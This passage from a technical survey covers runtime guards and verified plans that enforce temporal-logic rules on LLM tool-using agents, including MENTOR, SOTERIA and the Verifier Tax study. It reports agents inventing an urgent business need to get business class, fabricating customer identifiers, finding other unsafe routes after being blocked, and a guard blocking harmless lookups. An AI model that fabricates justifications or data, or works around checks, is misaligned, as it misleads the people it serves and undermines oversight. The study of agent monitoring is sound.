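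### A game between agent and environment

The formulas apply to complete runs, but MENTOR has to evaluate a single call in the middle of one. It therefore turns the formulas into a two-player game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses a call, the environment chooses the result, and the two continue to alternate. Each position records what the rest of the run must satisfy. After the distance check, for example, the weak-until rule is satisfied and no longer applies. If the result is below 500 km, a ban on flights replaces it. The call `done`, which ends the run, leads to the accepting position only if no duty is left unmet.

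MENTOR then computes a strategy template, which marks some calls at each position as unsafe and some as progressing. An unsafe call breaks a requirement at once or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a progressing call advances an open duty. The marks for the three formulas above are as follows.

| Position | Still required | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a distance check before any booking; a booking | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
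| Distance below 500 km | no flight; a booking | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| Distance 500 km or more | a booking | `done` | `book_train`, `book_flight` |
| Distance 500 km or more, booking confirmed | nothing more | none | `done` |

The agent may make any safe call, such as a second distance check, even if it doesn't bring the booking closer. Strategy templates come from earlier work on shields for learned policies, where runs may be endless.

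In this small example, the marks can almost be read directly from the formulas, but larger manuals require looking ahead. Suppose the travel manual also prohibited an agent that cancels a train reservation from booking another train on that route. The distance check has returned 300 km, and the agent is about to cancel an old train reservation. No rule forbids the cancellation, but afterwards the agent must book no flight, book no train, and eventually have a confirmed booking for one or the other. Each requirement can still be met on its own, but no run satisfies all three. A guard that tested each formula separately would allow the cancellation, and the failure would appear only at the end of the run.

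The standard way to find such calls is to work backwards through the graph. The search starts with the accepting position and repeatedly adds every position from which the agent can still reach one already included, until none are left to add. The remaining positions are lost, and any call that leads into one of them is unsafe.

Whether the agent "can still get there" depends on how much one assumes about the environment. Suppose the agent cancels its train reservation before checking the distance. If the distance turns out to be 700 km, it can still book a flight, but if it is 300 km, it has no option left. Requiring success in every run would rule out the cancellation, but it would also make the whole task impossible, because the airline could reject every booking. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the work on learned policies that MENTOR adapts, therefore distinguishes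 strategies that succeed in every run from strategies that succeed with probability 1. The MENTOR paper uses a more lenient definition than either, under which a call is safe if at least one compliant complete run still exists after it. The shield therefore keeps a good ending possible, but reaching it may still depend on how the environment responds.

### Delivering the advice

Before the first call, another language model, the labeler, turns the user's request into a structured record with the route, the class and "urgent: false". It also sorts free-text results into fixed categories, such as "500 km or more". Given these labels, all later decisions about calls are deterministic.

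MENTOR delivers its decisions in two ways. One is the prompt shield, which uses text. In the Toronto–Chicago example, the agent first tries to book a train. The shield blocks the call and sends the agent a message that names the violated rule and suggests `check_distance` with both cities filled in. An attempt to book a flight fails in the same way. The agent then checks the distance, which is 700 km, and tries to book business class. The shield blocks this too and suggests the same booking in economy class, which goes through. After an allowed call, the message lists any duties still open.

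The wording of the advice matters here because the booking tool's own rejection includes the rule that business class requires an urgent business need, and unguarded agents often responded by inventing one. MENTOR's suggestion omits this rule, and a reason the agent makes up later doesn't change the record of the request.

The token shield intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can only lead to the name of an unsafe tool. For arguments, it blocks only the token that would complete a forbidden value. If a token continues a progressing call, the shield increases its probability from p to p + ηb, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The boost strength η was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with every step in which the agent does not make the progressing call.

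If the model gives such a token a probability of 10% each time and the shield changes no other token, the first boost raises that probability to (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 40%. With b = 3, the probability is (0.1 + 1.5) / 2.5 = 64%. It keeps rising as b increases but never reaches 100%. The token shield requires access to the model's probabilities, so it works only with open-weight models. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are harmless on their own can be forbidden in combination.

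### Results on three benchmarks

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR in eight domains from three benchmarks. Four come from MANTRA, a benchmark by the same research group, and two of those adapt the retail and airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two come from AgentOrca, also called SOPBench, on which ContrAgent was tested. The other two come from SOP-Bench, which is a different benchmark from SOPBench.

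The agents used four open-weight models and two small proprietary ones. On MANTRA, the comparison included AgentSpec, DynaGuard and Progent, in which a language model writes and updates rules on what each tool may do. Agent-C was left out because its code was not public. The table shows the percentage of single runs that succeeded, as an unweighted average over the four MANTRA domains.

| Agent | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, tokens |
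|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 33 | 31 | 30 | 55 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 56 | 47 | 37 | 72 | 66 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62 | 65 | 59 | 45 | 68 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46 | 48 | 48 | 34 | 66 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57 | – | – | – | 69 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | – | – | – | 67 | – |

With text advice, Qwen3-8B did better than either proprietary model without a guard. The gains were smaller for agents that were already good, and with Qwen3.6-27B, AgentSpec beat MENTOR in two of the four domains. AgentSpec also benefited from MENTOR's translation loop, which wrote AgentSpec's rules for this test.

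The gains on AgentOrca were larger. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B never succeeded in all five runs of a task. With text advice, it did so on 76% of banking tasks and 85% of health-care tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B, the share rose from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in health care.

The size of the effect on MANTRA is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper gives two different figures for unguarded Qwen3-8B on the 47 tasks of one domain. The agent succeeded in all five runs on 45% of tasks in the main results, but on 28% in an appendix. Both are below the 64% it reached with text advice.

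MENTOR mostly made agents more consistent, but in some cases it reduced the range of tasks they could complete. In Sneaky Sasquatch, a MANTRA domain where the agent treats patients, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five runs on 49% of tasks without a guard and on 63% with MENTOR. The share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once in five runs fell from 95% to 86%. A mistake in the formulas could explain this drop, because it would make the same task fail in every run.

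The labeler can do more damage. In the same domain, Qwen3-8B with text advice succeeded in three runs out of three on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With each of five open-weight models as the labeler, the figure was between 2% and 7%, far worse than with no guard. With a small model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%.

Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results because its scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its hospital-admission tasks, an agent must look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them on to the registration tool. Unguarded Qwen3-8B passed on details that did not match its lookups in 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

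### Blocking without advice

The failed runs show why a guard for "eventually" requirements has to do more than block actions. In 20 runs of a business-class task like the one above, AgentSpec correctly blocked the business-class booking 13 times, but it did not provide an alternative action, and five runs ended without a flight booked.

In a more extreme case, Gemma 4 had to book an economy flight using the details of an earlier reservation. DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because the user had not confirmed them, although the manual required confirmation only for certain actions. The agent repeated the same three calls until it reached the step limit, without booking anything. In the studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, blocking unsafe actions also did not by itself lead to safe completion of the task.

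Advice helps only if the agent follows it. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 8B tried to give milk to a patient with low magnesium without first checking the inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested checking the inventory. The agent called other tools, tried again to give the milk, and the run ended with the patient untreated. Under the token shield, the agent couldn't write the forbidden call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

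### What refusing "done" guarantees

MENTOR refuses the call `done` while a duty is open. MPI-SWS's *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, a project page of the group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems behind MENTOR, describes the aim as guaranteeing that desired goals are eventually achieved. Refusing `done` falls short of this. The rule it enforces is

(¬done) W booked,

where "booked" stands for a confirmed booking by train or air. This is a safety property, since any violation is complete at the moment when the agent ends the run too early. An agent that searches for flights for ever satisfies it.

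*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that allow or block each call before it runs and never interfere with a run that complies with the policy. It proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which the gate's rule language can recognise the permitted beginnings of a run. The paper's counterexample is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate cannot take back a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with a compliant run in which a confirmation would have followed. As in the earlier refund example, an agent that never finishes the booking gives the gate no step to block.

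Other systems check an agent's claim that it has finished more thoroughly, but they don't close this gap. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), an agent that wants to stop must submit a certificate, which a program checks against a record of what the tools returned. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. This makes it harder for the agent to falsely claim that it has finished, but doesn't make it any more certain that the agent will finish.

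Refusing `done` gives partial correctness but not termination, to use the older terms that Lamport generalised to safety and liveness. A limit on the number of calls forces termination, but a run that hits the limit has not booked anything either.

MENTOR's experiments had such limits. On MANTRA, a run could contain at most 40 tool calls, and after 25 calls the shield accepted `done` even if a duty was still open. From then on, the shield no longer enforced even the safety property. Reaching that point was not rare for the weakest agent, Llama 3.1 8B, which proposed an average of 27.9 calls per airline task under the token shield, compared with 15.3 without a guard.

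Some agents can keep calling a model or a tool in a loop with no effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops. Their program reported 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, the code calls the model again whenever its reply requests another web search, and each round makes the message history longer. Common agent frameworks offer step limits, but developers leave them out or put them where they do not cover the loop. The count excludes agents that repeat themselves within a limit, which is a common failure. In tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and another did so in 28.9%.

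### Ranking functions

The well-foundedness argument for an eventually property classically uses a ranking function r, which assigns a whole number, zero or more, to every state of the program. r must fall by at least 1 at each step before the goal. If r starts at 12, the program must reach the goal within 12 steps, because r cannot fall below zero. Finding such a function can be hard, but checking a proposed one is more mechanical. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) therefore uses a language model to propose ranking functions for program loops and verifies each proposal separately.

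A single number is often not enough as a ranking function. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) consider agents that work in several steps, each with a fixed number of attempts. If a step uses up its attempts, the system may send the work back to an earlier step and restore the attempts of that step and every step after it. The number of remaining attempts then rises, so it cannot serve as a ranking function.

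Their solution uses a pair of numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left. The pair with the smaller first number is smaller, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Suppose a search step has three attempts, a booking step has five, and the run has two repair rounds. The pair starts at (2, 8), and every attempt lowers the second number. A repair that restores all attempts moves the pair to (1, 8), which is smaller than any pair beginning with 2. The pair cannot keep decreasing forever, and the run makes at most 3 × 8 = 24 attempts. The proof requires a single repair budget for the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step had its own budget, two steps could send work back to each other forever. The proof also assumes that every attempt ends and that no step is waiting for a person's approval.

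This ranking function counts down a budget, so it proves that the run stops, but not that the agent finishes the booking. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one of their own loops used up its attempts on every run, as the theorem allows, because the agent it called was returning empty output.

For the booking, r would have to measure how far the agent is from a confirmed booking. One candidate is the distance in meaning between successive drafts, which might be expected to shrink as the agent nears the end. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) studies a loop in which a critic reviews successive drafts. Its proof that the loop halts relies only on the maximum number of rounds, and the paper does not guarantee that the distance between drafts shrinks.

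MENTOR's game suggests a better candidate, the smallest number of calls that could still lead to a confirmed booking. For the trip to Chicago, this number is 2 at the start, 1 after the distance check and 0 once the booking is confirmed. It isn't yet a ranking function, because it doesn't decrease after a repeated distance check or a rejected booking.

Two further limits would turn it into one. Suppose that the agent may make at most four calls without progress before it has to attempt a progressing call, and that at most three such attempts fail in the whole run. The triple of distance, failures left and idle calls left then falls at every step, compared from left to right. A success lowers the first number, a failure the second and an idle call the third. The agent needs two successes, so it makes at most five attempts, each after at most four idle calls, and the booking is complete within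 25 calls. (In manuals where a call can open a new duty, the distance may rise again, and one would have to limit that too.)

A designer could enforce the limit on idle calls. MENTOR does not, because its template lets the agent make any safe call, and the token shield's growing boost only makes further delay less likely. A stricter system could make the progressing call itself after the fourth idle one. The agent would then finish on time, but the system would choose the flight.

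A weaker option is to watch for progress during the run and react when it stops. Bhardwaj and colleagues end a loop after a set number of attempts in which an independent check detects no change. With that number set to three and an overall limit of ten, a test program that made no progress after its second attempt stopped after its fifth. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data, when an agent keeps repeating a call, a reminder interrupts it and makes it write a summary. The reminder ended the repetition in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two reached the call limit.

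The limit on failures is an assumption about the airline, and no agent design can make it true. If every seat is sold, the agent cannot satisfy F booked. A requirement that an agent can meet would include that case, for instance F(booked ∨ reported_full), where reported_full means that the agent has told the user that no seats are left. This formula must be paired with an always rule that allows such a report only after a search has found no seats. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy the formula with a false report at the first step.

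## Always and eventually together: plans proved before they run

An agent may be able to satisfy an always rule and an eventually requirement separately but not together. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks that try to trick agents into harmful actions. The agents were allowed to read a customer's records but not to change anything. With the guard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on harmless tasks stayed the same in the telecom domain, where those tasks require no changes.

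Machine closure is the formal condition that excludes this conflict. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) defines it as requiring that every finite execution of a program can continue forever in a way that meets the liveness requirement. For an agent, this means that it can still reach the goal after any sequence of actions the rules allow. On DTap, the condition fails at the start for any task that requires a change. In the business-trip example, it fails later, when the agent cancels its train reservation, and MENTOR restores it by also blocking the cancellation.

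Machine closure guarantees only that a good continuation exists. The agent still has to find it.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents complete a task within the rules when a checker can reject their calls. They used τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 runs. In the first set-up, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked each call before it ran. The third added policy rules to the checker's prompt. If the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the last one went through anyway.

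The table compares the first and third set-ups. A "safe" success is a completed task with no policy violation, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and domain | Direct: all successes | Direct: safe successes | Checker: all successes | Checker: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
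| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the checker caught 94.1% of the non-compliant calls, yet the agent completed almost no tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. They consider it the most consequential empirical finding in their review but note that it rests on a single study.

The results support a weaker conclusion, because blocking cannot have destroyed safe success that was already close to zero without a checker. Over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved invented identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. A checker would probably not have helped, because it was prompted to approve every search for a customer's ID. Sah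 and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call.

Rejection did not usually end a run either. In the two set-ups with a checker, runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection alone and 7.7% for runs with both. Allowing more turns helped little. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30 and stayed there up to 80, while safe success remained near zero.

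Other guards have reduced task completion less. On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues found that five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with one that only refused calls, and 70.9% when the refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports an experiment in which task completion stayed between 34% and 38% under every guard strategy. In 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never switched to a different unsafe call.

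Sankar and colleagues also let Lean search for a permitted call close to the one it had refused. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can reduce the amount to 40. In a replay of old refusals, the search found a provably permitted call for 88 of the 252 caused by argument values. But changing the arguments does not help if the agent has skipped an earlier step.

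### A plan for cancelling a reservation

A plan can supply the missing steps in advance. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a plan, then tries to prove that the plan follows the rules before the agent calls any tool. A monitor also checks every call as the agent carries out the plan.

Their example is a customer who wants to cancel a reservation. Two of the airline's rules matter here. The agent must first check that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. (The full policy has further exceptions, such as for insured passengers.) The first version of the plan looks like this:

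| State | Guard | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | none | fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | none | compute `hrs`, the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | `hrs` ≤ 24 | none | DO_CANCEL |
| CHECK_RULES | `hrs` > 24 | none | NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | none | cancel the reservation | DONE |

Each row is a transition, which the agent can take only if its guard is true. The plan has two terminal states: DONE is "accepting" (the agent has completed the task), and NOT_PERMITTED is "halting" (it cannot properly continue). The second state avoids a conflict between the rules and the task. If the booking is 26 hours old, a compliant run cannot cancel it but can still end with a refusal. The plan's goal is therefore F(cancelled ∨ refused), which has the same form as the earlier requirement to book a trip or report that no seats are left.

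The plan contains a mistake, since it never checks whether the customer has already flown.

### The proof obligations

SOTERIA uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three things. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes what is known when the plan reaches s. At CHECK_RULES, Σ contains the facts guaranteed by the tool contracts for the two preceding calls. A contract consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result.

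The first obligation concerns these contracts. If the plan calls tool a with arguments v from state s under guard g, Dafny must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v),

where P is the tool's precondition. For the cancellation call, what the plan knows at DO_CANCEL must imply that the inputs are valid.

The second obligation, called progress, has two parts. Σ(s) must be satisfiable at every non-terminal state, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that no run can reach. The guards g₁, …, gₙ on the transitions out of s must also cover every possible case:

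Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ).

The guards at CHECK_RULES cover every case, because `hrs` is either at most 24 or above 24. If the second guard were `hrs` > 48, a 30-hour-old booking would leave the agent stuck, and Dafny would reject the plan.

The third obligation is compliance with the policy. The flown-status rule says that every cancellation c has an earlier check c′ of the same reservation, with the result that no flight has been flown:

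∀c: cancel → ∃c′: check_no_flown, with c′ before c, the same reservation, and result(c′) = true.

For the proof, SOTERIA adds a log of the calls along each path, with a step number for every entry. It requires the rule to hold at every terminal state. The rule holds at NOT_PERMITTED because the log contains no cancellation. At DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so the proof fails.

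SOTERIA reports the broken rule to the planner, which repairs the plan and resubmits it. The rule specifies the check's result as well as the check itself, so the repaired plan has to run the check and refuse the cancellation if the customer has already flown.

Larger plans can call smaller ones that SOTERIA has already verified. For instance, the plan for a request to cancel and refund combines a cancellation plan with a refund plan. The proof of the larger plan uses only the contracts of the smaller ones, just as it uses the contracts of tools.

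### Reading a file back

One rule in the experiments requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. In temporal logic, this is a response property for each file path p:

G(write(p) → F read(p)).

A monitor cannot enforce this rule by blocking calls, just as it could not enforce the earlier rule about confirming payments. If a plan has only finite paths, however, the rule becomes a condition on completed logs. At each terminal state, Dafny must prove that every write in the log is followed by a read of the same file path. If a plan writes a report, then reads it back on one branch but finishes immediately on another, the proof fails at the end of the second branch. He and colleagues emphasise accepting paths, but their encoding places the same condition on halting paths.

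This proof covers the plan, but the agent may still leave out the read. The monitor checks for unmet duties when the task ends, but He and colleagues describe no way to then force the missing call. The experiments also provide little evidence of how well the method handles such duties, because only two of the 98 rules require a later action, one for writing files and one for editing them. The others restrict the content of a call or require something to happen before it.

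### Why loops matter

The progress check does not prove that a plan terminates. Suppose a plan queries a refund's status and returns to the same state while the status is "pending". Every state is reachable, and the guards "pending" and "arrived" cover every possible status, so the plan passes. But if the status is always "pending", the run never ends. The policy check would not catch this either, because it applies at terminal states and such a run never reaches one. For example, a plan could write a file, enter the loop and never read the file back.

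The absence of dead ends is only a safety property, so termination needs a separate argument.

SOTERIA gets this argument by prohibiting loops. According to an appendix, plans must be acyclic, and SOTERIA rejects any transition back to an earlier state. He and colleagues explain that their encoding must process the states in a finite order. The restriction also provides a ranking function, the length of the longest path from the current state to a terminal one. In the cancellation plan, this length is 4 at LOOKUP and falls by at least 1 with each transition.

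The drawback is that a plan cannot include "ask again until the refund arrives". It can repeat an action for each item in a list, but not an unknown number of times.

A plan that always terminates may still end in a refusal. The three proof obligations alone would not rule out a plan that goes straight to NOT_PERMITTED. The agent can also depart from the plan. In the normal mode, it sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it may make any call the monitor allows, such as looking up a second reservation if the customer asks about one.

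A strict mode permits only the transitions in a fully verified plan, so it would block the lookup of the second reservation. After a blocked or failed call, the agent stays in the same state and tries again. The mode sets no limit on these attempts, so the agent might never finish even if its plan terminates. The experiments capped each run at 100 steps.

### Results on three benchmarks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They compared SOTERIA with four baselines: no guard; AgentSpec; NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks preconditions and other constraints during the run.

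In the table, "success" is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The first number is for the best baseline and the second for SOTERIA. The last column gives all completed tasks, including those with violations, first without a guard and then with SOTERIA.

| Model | Airline success | Retail success | Toolathlon success | Toolathlon completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
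| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 | 14.0 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 | 16.3 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 | 30.2 → 18.6 |

SOTERIA had 100% conformance throughout. As with Agent-C, the guard and the score used the same rules, which He and colleagues had corrected while auditing the results.

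They conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off, and the results on the airline and retail tasks agree with this. Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard completed 64% of airline tasks and 53.5% of retail tasks, counting those completed with violations, so SOTERIA increased completion as well as conformance.

On Toolathlon, the two Claude models did face a trade-off. Without a guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them within the rules. With SOTERIA, it completed eight, all within the rules. He and colleagues do not explain the drop in completion. Whether the result is an improvement depends on the rules. Losing a task is reasonable if it prevents the deletion of production data. But the most common violation on Toolathlon was writing a file without checking its surroundings first or reading it back afterwards, and a file can be correct without either check.

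The retail baseline for Opus also looks weak. The LLM Stats leaderboard *Tau2 Retail* lists the same model at 91.9%, slightly above its result with SOTERIA. The figures are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort and had the same model play the customer. In their test, Opus without SOTERIA often gathered the necessary information but did not act on it. It made the expected kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks. At least part of SOTERIA's gain came from a plan that specified the next step when the agent might otherwise have failed to act.

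### Proof or monitor?

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell shows success, then conformance, in per cent.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 / 74 | 32 / 54 |
| + verification | 46 / 80 | 32 / 56 |
| + smaller reusable plans | 50 / 80 | 38 / 58 |
| + monitor | 60 / 100 | 62 / 100 |

Verification alone had little effect, because the agent could still depart from a correct plan. Most of the improvement came with the monitor. With Gemini, the monitor left overall completion at 62% and eliminated all violations. The experiment does not show how much the proof contributes when there is a monitor, since no configuration combined the monitor with an unverified plan.

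Reusable plans made verification much easier. Using GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA fully verified 65 of 68 plans with them and 38 of 60 without them. If a plan is not fully verified after eight retries, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified version and relies on the monitor for the rest.

The main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, this time allowing only three planning retries. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec's conformance was 91.2%, so the two systems differed more clearly in conformance than in success.

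### The cost of checking longer tasks

Checking could require more computation as tasks grow longer. *The Verifier Tax* does not measure this growth, although its subtitle mentions "horizon dependent" trade-offs. Sah and colleagues vary the turn limit and report average model calls and tokens per run. The set-ups with a checker used 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as direct tool calling and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Token use rose by a larger factor because the planner and checker add messages to the history that later calls must process. With GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, the policy checker raised the average from 58,300 tokens to 128,700, and the 5% of runs with the highest token use each used about 335,000 or more.

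The added time and expense come from using a language model as the checker. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that verifying a single output this way can multiply the response time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. Verifying every step of a workflow adds time and expense at each step.

SOTERIA's monitor is an ordinary program and needs no solver during the run. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because early blocking kept the agent from taking long detours. The difference in total time grew with the number of steps.

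Planning is the expensive part of running SOTERIA. In a conversation, SOTERIA writes a new plan at each turn, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and its cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. SOTERIA completed fewer of the Toolathlon tasks, but each completed task still cost less, about $2.30 compared with $3.20 without it.

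## Infinitely often: agents that must keep answering and keep returning

SOTERIA's plans always come to an end, but some agents have no last step. A help-desk agent takes one request after another for as long as its owner runs it, and an agent that watches the pumps in a waterworks has to keep reporting to its overseer. Neither can discharge its duty by finishing one task, or a thousand. For the monitoring agent, the requirement is GF report. For the help desk, it is the response property

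G(request → F response),

which requires a response to every request, however late in the run the request arrives.

### Why a response property belongs to the recurrence class

The response property is a recurrence property, although its formula does not begin with GF. A finite beginning of a run is "settled" if every request in it has a response at the same step or later in that beginning. A run satisfies the response property exactly if infinitely many of its beginnings are settled, which is the form Manna and Pnueli require of a recurrence property.

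To see this, suppose that infinitely many beginnings are settled and that a request arrives at step i. Some settled beginning extends past step i, so it must contain a response to that request. Conversely, suppose every request gets a response. If requests eventually stop, every beginning that includes the response to the last request is settled. If requests never stop, responses never stop, and every beginning that ends with a response is settled because that response answers all earlier requests.

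The response property does not belong to any smaller class, because it reduces to GF response when a request arrives at every step. *A hierarchy of partial order temporal properties* (Kwiatkowska, Peled and Penczek) calls the whole recurrence class "response".

One response satisfies the formula for every open request, because the formula does not include a count of requests. If ten customers write in and the agent then answers one of them, the formula is satisfied for all ten. A designer who wants an answer for each customer needs a separate copy of the formula for each request, just as the rule about opening orders needed a copy for each order. The formula also does not define a response, so "I cannot help with that" qualifies unless the proposition excludes it.

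### Thirty properties of a host agent

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) contains the largest set of response properties for language-model agents so far. It specifies a host agent that takes a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, hands these to other agents or tools, and combines the results. For example, if a user asks the host agent to draw up a budget and invest $1,000, one agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment.

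Allegrini and colleagues state 16 properties of the host agent (HP1 to HP16) and 14 of the life cycle of a sub-task (TL1 to TL14). A sub-task starts in the state CREATED, may wait for other sub-tasks, and then passes through DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS. It ends as COMPLETED, CANCELED or ERROR, possibly after several failures and retries.

Most of the formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), which puts A ("on every continuation") or E ("on at least one continuation") in front of each temporal operator. AG(request → AF response) is true of a system exactly when all its runs satisfy G(request → F response), so the formulas that use only A fit into the four classes. The table gives the most precise class for each formula, assuming its propositions are independent.

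| Class | Host agent | Sub-task | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | HP7–HP11 | TL7–TL14 | 13 | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete (HP10) |
| Eventually | none | none | 0 | – |
| Infinitely often | HP1–HP6, HP12–HP14 | TL1–TL6 | 15 | Every request gets a response (HP1) |
| Eventually always | none | none | 0 | – |
| None of the four | HP15, HP16 | none | 2 | A reply is possible (HP15) |

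Allegrini and colleagues sort the properties differently, under headings such as liveness, completeness and fairness. All the properties under these three headings are response properties. TL5, which says that a sub-task cannot wait for others forever, is equivalent to the basic formula GF ¬waiting.

No formula is a pure "eventually" requirement, although TL1 comes close. It requires every created sub-task to eventually complete, end in an error or be cancelled. Since a sub-task is created only once, this amounts to a single F for each sub-task.

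The "eventually always" class is empty too. It could include a requirement that the host agent eventually stop using a tool that never works.

The "always" properties TL9 and TL11 make ERROR and CANCELED permanent, but no formula does the same for COMPLETED. The 14 properties therefore allow a completed sub-task to become READY and run again. If that sub-task makes the investment, the agent could invest the money twice.

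### Stated but not checked

The paper states these 30 properties without verifying any of them. Its case study has "verification" in the title, but it only explains which property should protect which part of the system against attack. Allegrini and colleagues leave deriving models from real code and checking them for future work.

A check would have been useful, because some of the properties conflict. Suppose the sub-task that gathers market data fails permanently and enters ERROR. Under HP10, the host agent must not then start the risk calculation, which depends on the data. HP1 requires a response to the user, but HP11 allows one only after the host agent has started every sub-task. Unless the host agent makes a new plan, it cannot tell the user that the request has failed without violating HP11.

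TL4 has a similar problem. It requires a sub-task in DISPATCHING to eventually reach IN PROGRESS. If the user cancels the sub-task while it is in DISPATCHING, TL11 requires it to stay in CANCELED forever, so TL4 is false.

### Properties of possible futures

In words, HP15 requires that it always be possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies. Its formula, EF response, is true if at least one possible run of the system contains a reply.

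This formula fits none of the four classes, because each class contains only properties that are sets of runs. A system has such a property if all its runs are in the set, so removing some of its possible runs can never make the property false. EF response is true of a host agent with two possible runs, one with a reply and one without, but it becomes false if a change to the program removes the run with the reply. Therefore, no set of runs can express it.

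The formula is also weaker than its description in words. "Always possible" would be AG EF response, which means a reply remains possible from every state the system can reach. A host agent that might reply once and then crashes permanently satisfies EF response but not AG EF response. MENTOR's test for a safe call is of the stronger kind, because it checks after each call whether a good ending still exists.

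The weak version, EF response, is still useful because it exposes a host agent that satisfies HP1 trivially by never being able to receive a request. But no number of observed runs without a reply can refute EF response, because a reply might occur in a run that nobody has seen.

### Searching for a cycle

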